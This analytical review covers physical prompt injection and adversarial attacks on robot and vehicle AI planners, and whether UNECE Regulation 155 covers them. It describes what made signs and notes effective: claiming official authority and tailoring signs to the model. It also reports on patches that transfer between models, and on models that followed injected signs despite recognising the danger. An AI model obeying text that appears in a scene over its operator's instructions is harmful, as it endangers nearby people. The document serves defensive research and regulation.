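In 2018 Kevin Eykholt, Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues altered stop signs so that an image classifier misread them. Kohno had earlier helped to start the research on the Impala. The classifier could only choose from a list of labels, so a successful attack produced a wrong label. Later models could also read, which gave attackers another option. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 finding that text laid over a picture could override what CLIP, an early model linking images and language, recognised in it. A robot with a vision-language model (VLM) uses it both to read the text in view and to decide what to do, so a written sign can change the robot's plan.

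### Text that a robot treats as an order

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed signs could change the decisions of VLMs that control drones and cars. The tests used GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. The models had to choose a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, pick out a police car from the air, or decide what a car should do next in traffic. The drone images came from simulators and the traffic images from a public collection of street photographs.

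For each image, the researchers chose a wrong answer in advance and counted how often the model gave it with and without a sign, since a VLM sometimes gives that answer anyway. On images they had not used to develop the signs, the signs raised GPT-4o's rate from 0% to 71% in the landing task, from 0% to 91% in the police search and from 2% to 82% in traffic. InternVL made more of these mistakes without a sign, but the signs affected it less. Its rates rose from 22% to 52% in landing, from 15% to 67% in the police search and from 33% to 51% in traffic, where the error margins overlap. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, improving a robot's ability to read text could make this attack easier.

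The researchers also ran the landing task as a simulated flight. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof, but with a sign it went to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs.

The hardware test used a small robotic car with a front camera and a second vehicle in its way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o output the command to proceed in 4% of cases. With a printed sign in view, it did so in 88% of cases in one arrangement and 92.5% in another. InternVL's rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%. These are rates of commands given for photographs from the car's camera, not rates of collisions.

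GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it detected the danger. In one case, its explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but it still directed the car to move forward because of the sign. In a separate traffic test, it followed the attacker's sign even though the scene also contained a real stop sign.

The researchers assumed an attacker who could neither touch the robot nor see inside the model, but who knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could query the same model beforehand. This preparation mattered, because some plain signs failed and the model still stopped for pedestrians. Signs tailored to individual landing images succeeded 84% of the time on those images but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs developed for many views at once succeeded 71% of the time on new images. An attacker who doesn't know the robot's viewpoint in advance therefore has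 more work to do.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested an attack closer to what an unskilled attacker might try. They wrote 20 short notes without refining them against the models, and photographed a robot arm's worktable, with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, in three layouts. Each photograph contained either one of the notes or a harmless greeting. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B had to plan how the arm should sort the items. The three models, three layouts, three versions of the worker's command, 21 texts (the 20 notes and the greeting) and ten repeats gave 5,670 queries. The arm never moved, so the study tested only planning.

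The notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini and 5% with Qwen, while the greeting never did. Notes that looked like ordinary labels had no effect on any model. Notes that claimed official authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the worker's command, and in 6% to 13% with Qwen.

More detailed commands from the worker did not protect the robot. Notes proposing a different sorting rule never succeeded when the worker's command stated no rule, but they succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when it did. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the notes an instruction to replace.

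The models had to explain their plans, and in 99.9% of successful attacks the explanation mentioned the note. The success rate *S* can therefore be split into two parts:

*S* ≈ *M* × *C*

Here *M* is the share of trials in which the model mentions the note, and *C* is the share of those trials in which the attack succeeds. Their product is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27 for GPT-4o, 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 0.29 for Gemini and 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05 for Qwen. Gemini mentioned the notes more often than GPT-4o but was less likely to follow them when it did, so the two were about equally vulnerable. Qwen mentioned the notes least often and was least likely to follow them when it did. The split between *M* and *C* is approximate because mentions were identified by keyword search, and a note may influence a model that doesn't mention it.

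The number of queries also makes the study look larger than it is. Each model's 1,800 attack trials cover only 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 different situations, because each was tested ten times with the same question and photograph, and with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible.

### Printed patches

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial patches on OpenVLA, a freely available vision-language-action model (VLA). They made the patches with full access to the model's internals. They ran most of the tests in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms, with 500 runs for each of its four task groups.

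OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs on average without a patch and in 28.3% with a patch of random noise. The weakest adversarial patch raised the failure rate to 51%, and the most effective ones made the robot fail every time, even with versions of OpenVLA that the researchers had not used to make the patches. Because random noise raised the rate only slightly, the presence of an odd-looking object explains little of this increase.

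Wang and colleagues then tried a patch on a real industrial arm, a UR10e, in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of them, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. More importantly, they do not say how often the arm failed without the patch. If the 43% includes every failed task, and the real arm was as unreliable as the simulated one, the patch would account for only about 20 of the 43 percentage points.

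During successful attacks, the robot moved erratically, which the researchers considered a danger to people nearby. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains how small errors can grow in such systems. A mistake in perception leads to a slightly wrong movement, and the robot then has to continue from the resulting position. The arm can end up far from where it should be even if no single component fails badly.

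Few attackers would have full access to the model inside somebody else's robot. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, therefore made a patch using OpenVLA and tested it on other models. Their main target was OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more reliable model derived from OpenVLA. In 400 simulated runs, a version of this model trained on all four groups of tasks succeeded 98.25% of the time without the patch and 5.75% with it. Patches made with six variants of Wang and colleagues' methods reduced the success rate only to between 41% and 69%.

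The patch was less effective in other conditions. Against versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained separately for each group of tasks, it reduced success from 97% to 43.5%. A patch made on a model trained with recordings of real robots reduced success to 40% for the combined version and 61.5% for the separate ones. Lu and colleagues call these results "physical", but the results appear to come from the same simulated tasks. They also report some effect on π0, a VLA with a different design, and describe it as the hardest case.

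The patch probably transfers because related models represent images in similar ways. In the study, a single linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's internal image data from the other's. A robot maker that adapts a public model may therefore inherit its weaknesses, much as GM took on flaws where its suppliers' code met other software. Attackers can also study a public model.

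### Interference with the camera

An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes Phantom Menace, an attack framework that uses physical signals such as light to corrupt the image as the camera captures it, before any software processes it.

Such an attack requires equipment that can affect the sensor, while an attack using a sign requires only paper. Sensor attacks and printed patches must both keep working as the robot moves. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that physical attacks must also withstand obstructions and the camera's automatic exposure.

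Retraining the model may help less against this attack than against a patch, because a model can't recover details that the camera never recorded. A robot could compare the image with readings from another type of sensor, but this adds cost, and the second sensor may have its own weaknesses. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* concludes that robots need to authenticate their physical surroundings, though this is hard to do in practice.

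### Ordinary objects in a dangerous arrangement

In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed only the positions of objects already in the scene. Suppose a robot has to clear a desk on which one object supports a heavier one. Removing the lower object is part of the task, but it makes the heavier one fall. The attacker has added no text or pattern, the camera works and the instruction is harmless.

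The researchers built a safe layout, a trap and a control for each task. In the control, they moved the same objects by a similar amount without creating the hazard. This is a strength of the study because it separates the effect of the danger from the effect of an unfamiliar scene.

One study tested OpenVLA, π0 and three other models that control robot movements in simulation, with 140 trap trials each. The robots caused an accident in 79% to 93% of the traps, compared with at most 1.4% of the controls. They completed 81% to 96% of the tasks in the safe layouts, so they were generally competent. In most comparisons, their actions were identical in the safe and trap layouts. Two world models, which predict what will happen next, did no better at avoiding the traps.

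The result held on real robots. The researchers ran 420 trials in each type of layout, using OpenVLA, π0 and a third model called RDT. Accidents occurred in 82.4% of trials in the trap layouts and 1.2% of trials in the safe layouts. The robots completed only 59% of the tasks in the safe layouts, but they could still have caused accidents during the tasks they didn't finish.

Human judges given the images and instructions for 30 scenes classified 95.7% correctly, averaged over safe and hazardous cases, while models did little better than chance on a prediction task. The images therefore contained the information needed to recognize the dangers, but the models failed to work out what would happen.

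Whether to call this an attack is debatable. A careless colleague could leave objects in the same positions, and a robot that can't predict the result is unsafe whoever put them there. Some of the hazards, such as gripping an object too shallowly or carrying it too fast, seem to depend on how the robot moves as well as on the layout. But a malicious person could exploit this failure, and would only need to see the scene and move objects.

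### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against misleading text is to tell the model to ignore it. When Samarakoon and colleagues added such an instruction, the success rate of the notes fell to 0.3% with Gemini and to zero with Qwen. With GPT-4o it fell only to 6.7%, and under one version of the worker's command the model still followed some of the notes every time. They also tried asking the model whether the plan matched the worker's command. This left success rates of 4.1% with GPT-4o, 2.9% with Gemini and zero with Qwen, but it requires an extra query for every plan.

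One defence stopped every attack by covering all text in the image before it reached the model. None of the defences made the robot worse at sorting fruit, but that task involved no reading. A robot that fetches medicines or finds goods on warehouse shelves has to read labels, so this defence would stop it from doing part of its job.

Burbano and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for robots in public places. Requiring proof that an instruction comes from an authorised person can work in a home with known users. But on a street, a road worker unknown to the robot may hold up a sign with essential safety information. A car that ignored all such signs would resist the attack but cause other accidents.

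Liu, Guo and colleagues see this as a question of authority. A robot has to determine both what a piece of text means and what the text is allowed to change. For example, a hospital robot might use a label to identify the medicine in a box, but the label should not be able to change which patient receives it. A filter for malicious wording would miss many attacks, because the text may be harmless in itself. Robot designers would have to build limits on the text's authority into the planning system. The instruction that Samarakoon and colleagues tested is only a simple version of this idea.

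Defences against patches have done less well. Wang and colleagues tested their patches against four existing defences for image models, most of which failed to stop them. They suggest training VLAs on a wider range of robots and scenes, and checking whether the joint positions a model infers for the arm are physically possible. Models can also be trained on examples of the attacks, but Lu and colleagues consider this impractical for large VLAs because it needs enormous amounts of data and computing, and can make the robot worse at its normal work.

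To guard against dangerous layouts, Liu, Lei and colleagues trained a separate vision-language model to predict the consequences of each proposed action and block actions that looked hazardous. In simulation, this guard reduced the average accident rate from 83% to 7%. It also lowered average success in safe layouts from 87% to 82%, because it blocked some harmless actions or otherwise interfered. Each check took about 0.17 seconds. The researchers ran the checks alongside the robot's own computations to limit delays, but an irreversible action still has to wait for the result.

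Simpler methods were less effective given the same amount of time. Prompting a model to reason step by step cut the accident rate by 47 percentage points, while the guard cut it by 76. The researchers also trained the robot's own model to take precautions without a separate guard. The accident rate was still 49%, and the success rate in safe layouts was only 38%.

On real robots, the guard reduced accidents in trap layouts from 82.4% to 19.5%. Tasks that required reaching past an obstacle remained the most dangerous, with accident rates of 35% to 50%. Overall success in safe layouts hardly changed, although RDT's fell from 56% to 50%. The researchers did not measure how often guarded robots finished the task safely in trap layouts. A robot that simply stopped would avoid accidents but might be of little use.

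None of these defences was tested against attacks designed to defeat it. The guard performed well on scenes left out of its training, but those scenes involved the same seven types of hazard as the training scenes. An attacker who knew about a defence would look for something it missed, so the measured rates are probably closer to a best case. Samarakoon and colleagues list attacks refined against the models as future work.

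### How far the results reach

The table lists measurements for signs, patches and rearranged objects. The studies count different things, so percentages in different rows can't be compared directly.

| Study and setting | Models | Trials | Without attack → with attack | What the attacker needed | Defence and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, simulated and street images | GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 | More than 100 images | Chosen wrong answer: GPT-4o 0–2% → 71–91%; InternVL 15–33% → 51–67% | The task, the standing instructions and queries to the model | None measured |
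| Burbano and colleagues, small real car | GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 | Photographs from the car's camera | Wrong command: GPT-4o 4% → 88–92.5%; InternVL 17% → 42–54% | As above | None measured |
| Samarakoon and colleagues, photographs of an arm's worktable | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B | 5,670 queries | Attacker's chosen plan: 0% → 27%, 29% and 5% | A rough idea of the task | Covering text: 0%, but the robot can't read labels |
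| Wang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA | 500 runs per group of tasks | Failed tasks: 23.5% → up to 100% | Full access to the model or a related one | Four techniques, mostly ineffective |
| Wang and colleagues, real UR10e arm | OpenVLA | 100 | Successful attacks: no baseline → over 43% | As above | None measured on the arm |
| Lu and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT, combined version | 400 runs | Completed tasks: 98.25% → 5.75% | Full access to a related public model | None measured |
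| Liu, Lei and colleagues, simulation | Five models, including OpenVLA and π0 | 140 traps per model | Accidents: 0–1.4% → 79–93% | A view of the scene and the chance to move objects | Guard: 4–10%, with a small loss of success and 0.17 s per check |
| Liu, Lei and colleagues, real robots | OpenVLA, π0, RDT | 420 per type of layout | Accidents: 1.2% → 82.4% | As above | Guard: 19.5%, with little overall loss of success |

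The physical evidence is strongest for attacks that rearrange objects, where researchers used three models, a matched control and hundreds of trials. The sign attacks have good baselines, but their hardware results concern commands given in response to photographs. The evidence that patches work on a real arm is weaker because it comes from 100 trials without a stated baseline. The 100% failure rate in simulation should not be taken as a forecast for robots in factories.

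The outcomes also differ in seriousness. A robot arm that fails to pick up a cup may not have endangered anyone. Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend measuring what finally happens in the robot's surroundings, including collisions, and not only the model's answer. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Liu, Lei and colleagues used accidents as its main measure on real robots.

Commercial robots may have safeguards that the test systems lacked. In the test with the small car, the VLM's command alone determined the outcome. A product might have a separate distance sensor that stops it before a collision, whatever the VLM decides. That sensor would help less against a sign that sends a delivery to the wrong place, because the robot would still be moving safely.

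The choice of models also limits the results. All three studies of VLAs used OpenVLA or its relatives, partly because researchers can examine an open model. Keeping a model secret makes adversarial patches harder to develop, but it offers little protection against signs and rearranged objects, which don't require access to the model's internals. The VLMs in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Results for one model are also a poor guide to another, since Qwen was five to six times less vulnerable than the other two when tested with the same notes and photographs.

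The scenes were mostly simple. Samarakoon and colleagues used one table and one kind of task, and Liu, Lei and colleagues chose physical tasks whose hazards they could measure and reset safely. In a busy storeroom, a sign might have less effect because it is out of view or surrounded by dozens of others. But more people would have a chance to put one up, and it might go unnoticed.

These experiments partly answer the objection that anyone close enough to put up a sign could damage the robot by hand. The attacker in the study by Burbano and colleagues never touches the robot, and in the landing task needs only to control a rooftop below it. A sign could also affect every susceptible robot that passes, even after the attacker has left. But unlike the Impala attack, which worked over the phone network from any distance, these attacks require someone to put something in each place where they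 are meant to work.

None of these studies describes a malicious attack outside research. This is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because the researchers were running experiments, not collecting incidents. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that 29 of the 58 published attacks in their survey involved perception, but they warn that such counts reflect researchers' interest rather than how often attacks occur.

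An attack could also be mistaken for an ordinary error by the robot. Someone may have removed the sign or moved the objects back before an investigator arrives, and the robot's software would show no trace of a break-in. To tell the difference, investigators would need the camera images from the moment of the accident and, for a VLM planner, any explanation the model recorded.

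## Does the wording of Regulation No. 155 reach these attacks?

R155 covers only road vehicles, so it does not apply to most of the robots that researchers have attacked. For road vehicles, its general duties are broad enough to cover attacks that use a misleading sign or an adversarial patch. But its specific remedies mostly protect messages, software and access to the vehicle, and putting up a sign does not interfere with any of these.

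### Which machines are in scope

Paragraph 1.1 limits R155 to vehicles of Categories L, M, N and O that have at least one electronic control unit. Category L covers motorcycles and other light vehicles, M covers passenger vehicles, N covers goods vehicles, and O covers trailers. These categories come from UNECE's *Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles*, a set of recommendations that accompanies the UN Regulations.

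Storeroom robot arms, hospital robots, humanoids and drones belong to none of these categories. Such a robot may have the same model and weakness as a vehicle, but an authority could not bring it under R155 by interpreting the list of threats broadly. UNECE defines cybersecurity as a condition of "road vehicles and their functions". Governments would need a different rule to cover other robots.

Driverless delivery vehicles are the borderline case. A driverless van that carries parcels on public roads is most naturally a goods vehicle, which EU law already covers. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) is the EU's framework law for approving motor vehicles and trailers. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022) cover technical requirements, including those for fully automated vehicles made in small series. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) explain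 in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that the framework law allows exemptions for new technologies as long as road safety and environmental protection do not suffer, so an unusual design need not be an obstacle.

A smaller delivery vehicle might belong to Category L, where R155 has applied to self-driving light four-wheelers from the start.

A robot that carries meals along the pavement at walking pace needs no vehicle approval if national law does not treat it as a road vehicle, and R155 then does not apply. Two delivery machines with the same vision-language model (VLM) could therefore face different rules because one uses the road and the other the pavement. The pavement robot's lower speed and weight are a good reason for less strict rules on braking, but a weaker reason for rules that leave out misleading signs, since the robot spends all day among people who could hold one up.

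A robot can also be mounted on a vehicle. Suppose a company fits a van with an arm that unloads parcels, using its own camera and VLM. Under the draft exemption for equipment that draws only power from the vehicle, the arm would need no further assessment if it is unmodified and complies with the other cybersecurity rules that apply to it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to a June 2026 review of the plans for approving components separately (GlobalAutoRegs), equipment that sends data to the vehicle or controls it would need its own approval and a joint risk analysis. The arm could injure someone beside the van without exchanging any data with the van, and its safety would then depend on other laws.

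### The case for coverage

UNECE defines a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. The definition does not require a network connection or a break-in. A model that follows instructions on strangers' signs also fits the definition of a vulnerability. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" in addition to the threats listed in Annex 5.

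WP.29 has also adopted an interpretation document for R155, which it amended in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Italy's transport ministry reproduces much of the 2022 version in its audit guide. That version does not mention cameras, images or AI models, but its wording supports a broad reading. According to UNECE, manufacturers should consider "all probable sources of risk", and their analysis may include the environment in which a system operates. They must base this analysis on an up-to-date understanding of threats. The sources listed for keeping the assessment current include conferences and platforms where companies share information about vulnerabilities. After the published experiments with signs and patches, the maker of a VLM-driven vehicle would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known about the risk.

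Some entries in Annex 5 come close to describing these attacks. Entry 32.1 includes "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" and gives the example of a magnet that interferes with a Hall effect sensor on the gearbox. This kind of sensor measures magnetic fields, which the vehicle can use to calculate how fast a part is turning. An attacker who holds a magnet next to the sensor can make the vehicle miscalculate that speed without altering any software or stealing a password, because the sensor correctly measures a field that the magnet has changed.

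An adversarial patch works in much the same way, because the camera records the pattern correctly but the model misinterprets it. So R155 already lists one perception-level attack, though a very simple one.

The table compares the entries that come closest to a misleading sign with the remedies that Annex 5 provides for them.

| Entry | Threat | Listed remedy | Would the remedy help against a sign? |
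|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | False messages that imitate a genuine sender | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | No, because an ordinary sign carries no proof of origin |
| 6.1 | Accepting information from an untrusted source | The same | No, for the same reason |
| 15.1 | Someone tricks an owner, operator or mechanic into enabling an attack | Give each user only the access they need | The principle would help, but the entry is about people |
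| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | No, because the attacker does not use remote access |
| 20.3 and 20.4 | Evading monitoring systems and falsifying driving data | Access controls, and possibly comparing data from different sources | Comparing data could help |
| 32.1 | Manipulated hardware or sensor information | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | No, because nobody gains access to the vehicle |

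Comparing data from different sources is the most useful of these remedies. A vehicle could check a sign against its map, its planned route or information from the road authority. However, Annex 5 lists this only as something that "could" mitigate attacks on sensors or transmitted data, alongside entries about falsified mileage and similar fraud, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that it is not obligatory.

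The remedy for entry 15.1, which is to grant only the access needed, is closer to what researchers recommend. Liu, Guo and colleagues want designers to limit what the text in a scene is allowed to change, which amounts to applying the same rule to a sign. The drafters of this entry had in mind an owner who loads malware by mistake, but a model that obeys a sign makes a similar error.

### The case against

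R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It does not define a cyber threat or a cyber-attack, and in ordinary usage both involve an attack on or through computers. A manufacturer could argue that a roadside sign is neither, since every component in the vehicle still works as designed.

The headings in Annex 5 support this narrower reading. Entry 6.1 comes under communication channels, so the untrusted "information" is probably a message. Entry 16.3 comes under the connectivity of vehicle functions, and its wording may refer only to short-range wireless sensors. The magnet in entry 32.1 is an example of physically manipulating the vehicle's systems, whereas a sign can stand several metres away. Only two of the 67 examples in Part A mention sensors. Part B repeats entry 32.1 to match it with a remedy but leaves out the words about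 sensor information.

*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) argues more generally that the UN rules and the technical standard ISO/SAE 21434 assume deterministic components with well-defined behaviour, and so do not account for flawed reasoning or for an attacker who manipulates a system's goals. The criticism is fair for much of Annex 5, but not for the general duties in paragraph 7.3, which apply to an unpredictable component as much as to a brake controller.

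Nobody will examine deliberate attacks on sign recognition if the security team leaves signs to the safety team and the safety team considers only accidental confusion. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that vehicle safety standards do not consider an attacker. Somebody could still argue that mistakes in perception belong to safety engineering, because one of its standards, ISO/PAS 21448, might cover a vehicle that misreads a sign. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes how this standard deals with functions that are unsafe because of their limited performance or foreseeable misuse.

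R155 itself separates the two fields less strictly. It requires authorities to have staff with suitable skills, and the footnote that gives ISO/SAE 21434 as an example also names ISO/PAS 21448.

On balance, the broader reading is more convincing. R155 protects the vehicle's functions, and a sign that sends a vehicle the wrong way disrupts one of them. The regulation's list of threats is also explicitly incomplete. And it would be odd to cover a magnet beside a gearbox but not a patch in front of a camera.

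The regulation's wording about sensors best fits shining light into the camera to corrupt its image, followed by using a patch. A misleading sign is a less clear case, because the camera records it correctly and the model reads it correctly. Rearranged objects fit worst, because nothing in the scene is false and the robot only fails to predict what will happen. An authority would probably treat that failure as a safety problem, regardless of who moved the objects.

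### A dispute over satellite signals

Regulators have already argued about a signal that vehicles could not authenticate. Entry 4.1 lists satellite navigation messages as an example of what an attacker might imitate, and the listed remedy requires the vehicle to verify their authenticity. SAE, the association of vehicle engineers, asked for clarification in May 2022 and raised the matter again in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SAE's expert said that cryptographic authentication might be a good solution but that Annex 5 should not list the example until the technology was in wide use. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, confirmed that the technology had not yet been deployed.

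The UK's representative thought this was a misunderstanding, because R155 does not mandate any technology. The US representative replied that the listed method was unavailable, that Annex 5 mentioned no alternatives, and that other technology could perform equally well. SAE's expert agreed that the regulation itself did not require authentication. But he said that an example could become a requirement in practice, as had already happened to a company two levels down the supply chain. GRVA postponed the question to its next session. The January 2025 text still contains the example.

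The dispute is a useful precedent because satellite signals, like signs, come from outside the vehicle and influence where it goes. The disagreement was about the remedy, and nobody argued that R155 should ignore false satellite signals. Satellite operators can add authentication to their signals, but a road worker's handwritten notice will probably never carry a digital signature that a vehicle can check. If an auditor insisted on applying the listed remedy to signs, a manufacturer could comply only by making its vehicles ignore most signs.

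R155 lets a manufacturer replace a listed remedy that is irrelevant or insufficient. Under UNECE's interpretation document, the manufacturer can support its choice with a risk assessment, so that it can adopt new defences. The SAE expert's example suggests that auditors and customers do not always accept this flexibility.

### A misleading sign and a delivery van

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a small driverless grocery van. An outside company supplies the van's VLM, which uses camera images to determine whether the van continues, turns or stops. Someone puts up a sign near a junction, and the model processes it as an instruction to turn into a pedestrian square. The van is hypothetical, but published experiments have shown this kind of error in simulation and on photographs from a small robotic car.

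The manufacturer must identify the van's critical elements and justify its selection. The camera and the VLM qualify because they affect safety. The manufacturer must then consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5, including manipulated sensor information, and any other relevant risk. So the procedure works for identifying the risk if the team thinks of the sign.

However, the regulation gives manufacturers an incentive to leave the risk of misleading signs out of their assessments. Leaving an identified risk untreated is a ground for refusing approval. If a manufacturer never records the risk, that ground does not apply, and the authority would have to show that the assessment was incomplete.

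The impact rating depends on what else can stop the van. If the VLM's decision is final, the van could hit a pedestrian, so the impact is severe. If a separate distance sensor triggers the brakes for obstacles, the more likely result is a blocked square and a late delivery, which the team might rate as moderate.

A simple sign requires little time, expertise, inside knowledge, access or equipment, so the feasibility rating could be high. The formula used earlier for a forged software update then gives a risk value of 5 (1 + 2 × 2) without the distance sensor and 3 (1 + 1 × 2) with it.

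However, none of the five factors directly measures how often the attack works. Samarakoon and colleagues found that some models are much less susceptible than others. The manufacturer would get the same risk value if it chose one of these, unless it counted the lower success rate as extra effort for the attacker. It could add a factor for the success rate, as ud din and Ahmed proposed for detectability. But a low rate can be misleading, because the sign stays in place. If 100 vans pass it in a day and the attack works 5% of the time, five vans will turn into the square on average.

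The manufacturer can explain why verifying messages and preventing unauthorised access would not help, and then choose another remedy. For example, it could let text in the scene slow or stop the van but not send it off its planned route. A genuine diversion would then leave the van waiting for a remote operator, which is inconvenient but usually safe. The manufacturer could also have the van check the sign against a map, although a map may not show a diversion that began an hour ago.

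R155 requires the remedy to be proportionate, and the interpretation document requires the remaining risk to be within limits the manufacturer has set. Neither document gives a maximum. One company might accept that its vans obey one misleading sign in 1,000, and another might accept one in 20. An authority could challenge either figure, but R155 contains no number to support the challenge.

**Testing.** Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of its security measures. UNECE says the manufacturer could provide evidence of what it tested and why, how it ran the tests, who performed them and what counted as a pass. Documenting these details is good practice for any test, but it leaves the difficult choices to the manufacturer.

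A van given a forged software update either rejects the file or installs it, and the signature check should behave the same way next time. A VLM, however, may ignore a sign from one angle and follow it from another, so a single successful test provides little evidence. R155 does not specify how many signs, viewpoints or repetitions would be sufficient. If the distance sensor has reduced the risk value to 3, the technical service may leave this risk out of its sample, because it concentrates on risks rated as high.

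Under Regulation No. 155, the van must be able to detect attacks and keep data for investigating them. Software that looks for intruders would find none, but the van could raise an alarm whenever its plan departs from the approved route.

For investigations, the interpretation document mentions logs, error codes, operating data and information from the manufacturer's servers. Its list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention camera images. Pictures of a street also show passers-by, so privacy law may limit how long the manufacturer can keep them. The document suggests a circular buffer, which overwrites its oldest data when it is full. This saves space, but the van may erase the only picture of the sign before anyone notices the wrong turn.

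**Reporting.** The manufacturer's yearly report depends on its monitoring, which can draw on sources outside the vehicle. UNECE includes social media among these sources, and a video of a van in a pedestrian square might well appear there first.

But the manufacturer must first recognise the incident as an attack. If its staff record the wrong turn as an ordinary driving error, the incident may never reach the security team or appear in the report. Since R155 does not define a cyber-attack, the manufacturer has considerable freedom to decide what counts as one. An authority could reduce the problem by asking manufacturers to report all unexplained departures from the route, whatever the suspected cause.

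**Updating the van.** Under the interpretation document, the manufacturer should set its own deadlines for responding, based on how serious the problem is, and justify them. The manufacturer can quickly tighten the rule about what a sign may change, but retraining or replacing the model takes longer. It is also harder to assess, because a new version that ignores this sign may be more susceptible to other signs or may drive differently.

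The manufacturer must also notify the authority, which can accept the change or require further assessment. This procedure suits model updates because it doesn't require the authority to assume that the new software is safer. But R155 does not specify how much of the earlier testing the manufacturer must repeat. When a change is confined to one control unit, engineers can often show which functions it affects. They can't easily do this for a retrained model, because retraining may affect any of its decisions.

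### The model provider as a supplier

VCA says suppliers cannot obtain R155 approval themselves, so any security requirements for the company that makes the van's VLM must come through the manufacturer. The regulation refers to "contracted suppliers" and service providers, and the interpretation document gives cloud providers as an example of service providers. So a company that supplies a model under contract is covered whether the model runs in the van or on the company's own servers.

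According to UNECE, a manufacturer fails this part of the audit if its relevant supply contracts contain no cybersecurity requirements. To pass, it needs a deep understanding of its supply chain and a documented division of responsibilities, and the two companies must support each other during incidents. A contract for the van's model could reasonably require the provider to:

- identify the exact version of the model and give notice before changing or withdrawing it
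- share the results of its own tests with misleading text and adversarial patches, including the method
- report newly discovered weaknesses within a fixed number of days
- allow the manufacturer and the technical service to test the model under realistic conditions
- keep the records needed to investigate an incident, if the model runs on the provider's servers
- support the model for a stated period

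The notice period matters most for a model that runs remotely, because the provider could replace it overnight without sending any software to the van. R155 requires notification when a "vehicle type" changes but does not specify whether a change on another company's server counts. A manufacturer would be wise to assume that it does, because after the change the approval documents would describe a model that the van no longer uses.

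A long support period may be the hardest demand to meet. The manufacturer's duties continue until the last van is off the road, which could take 15 years or more. A provider may have little reason to maintain a model for that long when it has newer ones to sell. If the provider withdraws the model, the manufacturer must either adapt the vans to another model and assess them again or take them out of service.

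No provider can guarantee that its model will never follow a misleading sign. The provider also does not know the van's routes, speed or other sensors, which determine whether a mistake is dangerous. The manufacturer has this information but may know little about how the provider trained the model, so neither can assess the risk properly alone.

Regulators have had the same difficulty with physical components. The June 2026 review in GlobalAutoRegs concluded that manufacturers would struggle to assess the risks on their own and would need contracts for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Under the plans for separate approval, the maker of an approved unit would also have to tell the vehicle manufacturer when support ends (GlobalAutoRegs). The UN task force intends to submit a working document in January 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). The plans are for electrical and electronic units, so a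 computer with the model installed might qualify, but the model alone probably would not.

Contracts also become weaker further down the supply chain. According to the interpretation document, a manufacturer can bind its direct suppliers and require them to bind theirs, but legally binding requirements are difficult to pass on beyond that. If the manufacturer buys a complete driving system from a company that licenses the VLM from another, the model provider is a second-level supplier, and the firms that collected or labelled the model's training data are at the third level.

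R155 puts pressure on the manufacturer instead of the provider. If the provider won't share enough information, the authority must refuse to approve the van, but the provider loses at most a customer. A large carmaker could probably negotiate good terms, but a small maker of delivery vans may have to accept the provider's standard contract or choose another model.

The manufacturer could also download a model that anyone can use. It may then have no supplier to make demands of, because publishing a model does not oblige the developer to answer a van maker's questions or fix flaws. The manufacturer could examine the model directly, test it without asking permission and keep the same version for as long as it liked. But it would have to find and fix weaknesses on its own, and attackers could study the same model.

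## How could an approval authority test resistance to these attacks?

An authority could show a vehicle misleading signs and adversarial patches and count how often they fool it. A good result would apply only to the attacks and conditions tested, so the authority would need other evidence. UN bodies have started to set out how authorities should judge self-driving vehicles, but the published material on this work has little about deliberate deception.

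### Why a pass mark is hard to set

Suppose a technical service tests the driverless grocery van in 300 independent trials with misleading signs, and the van ignores every sign. If the van's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

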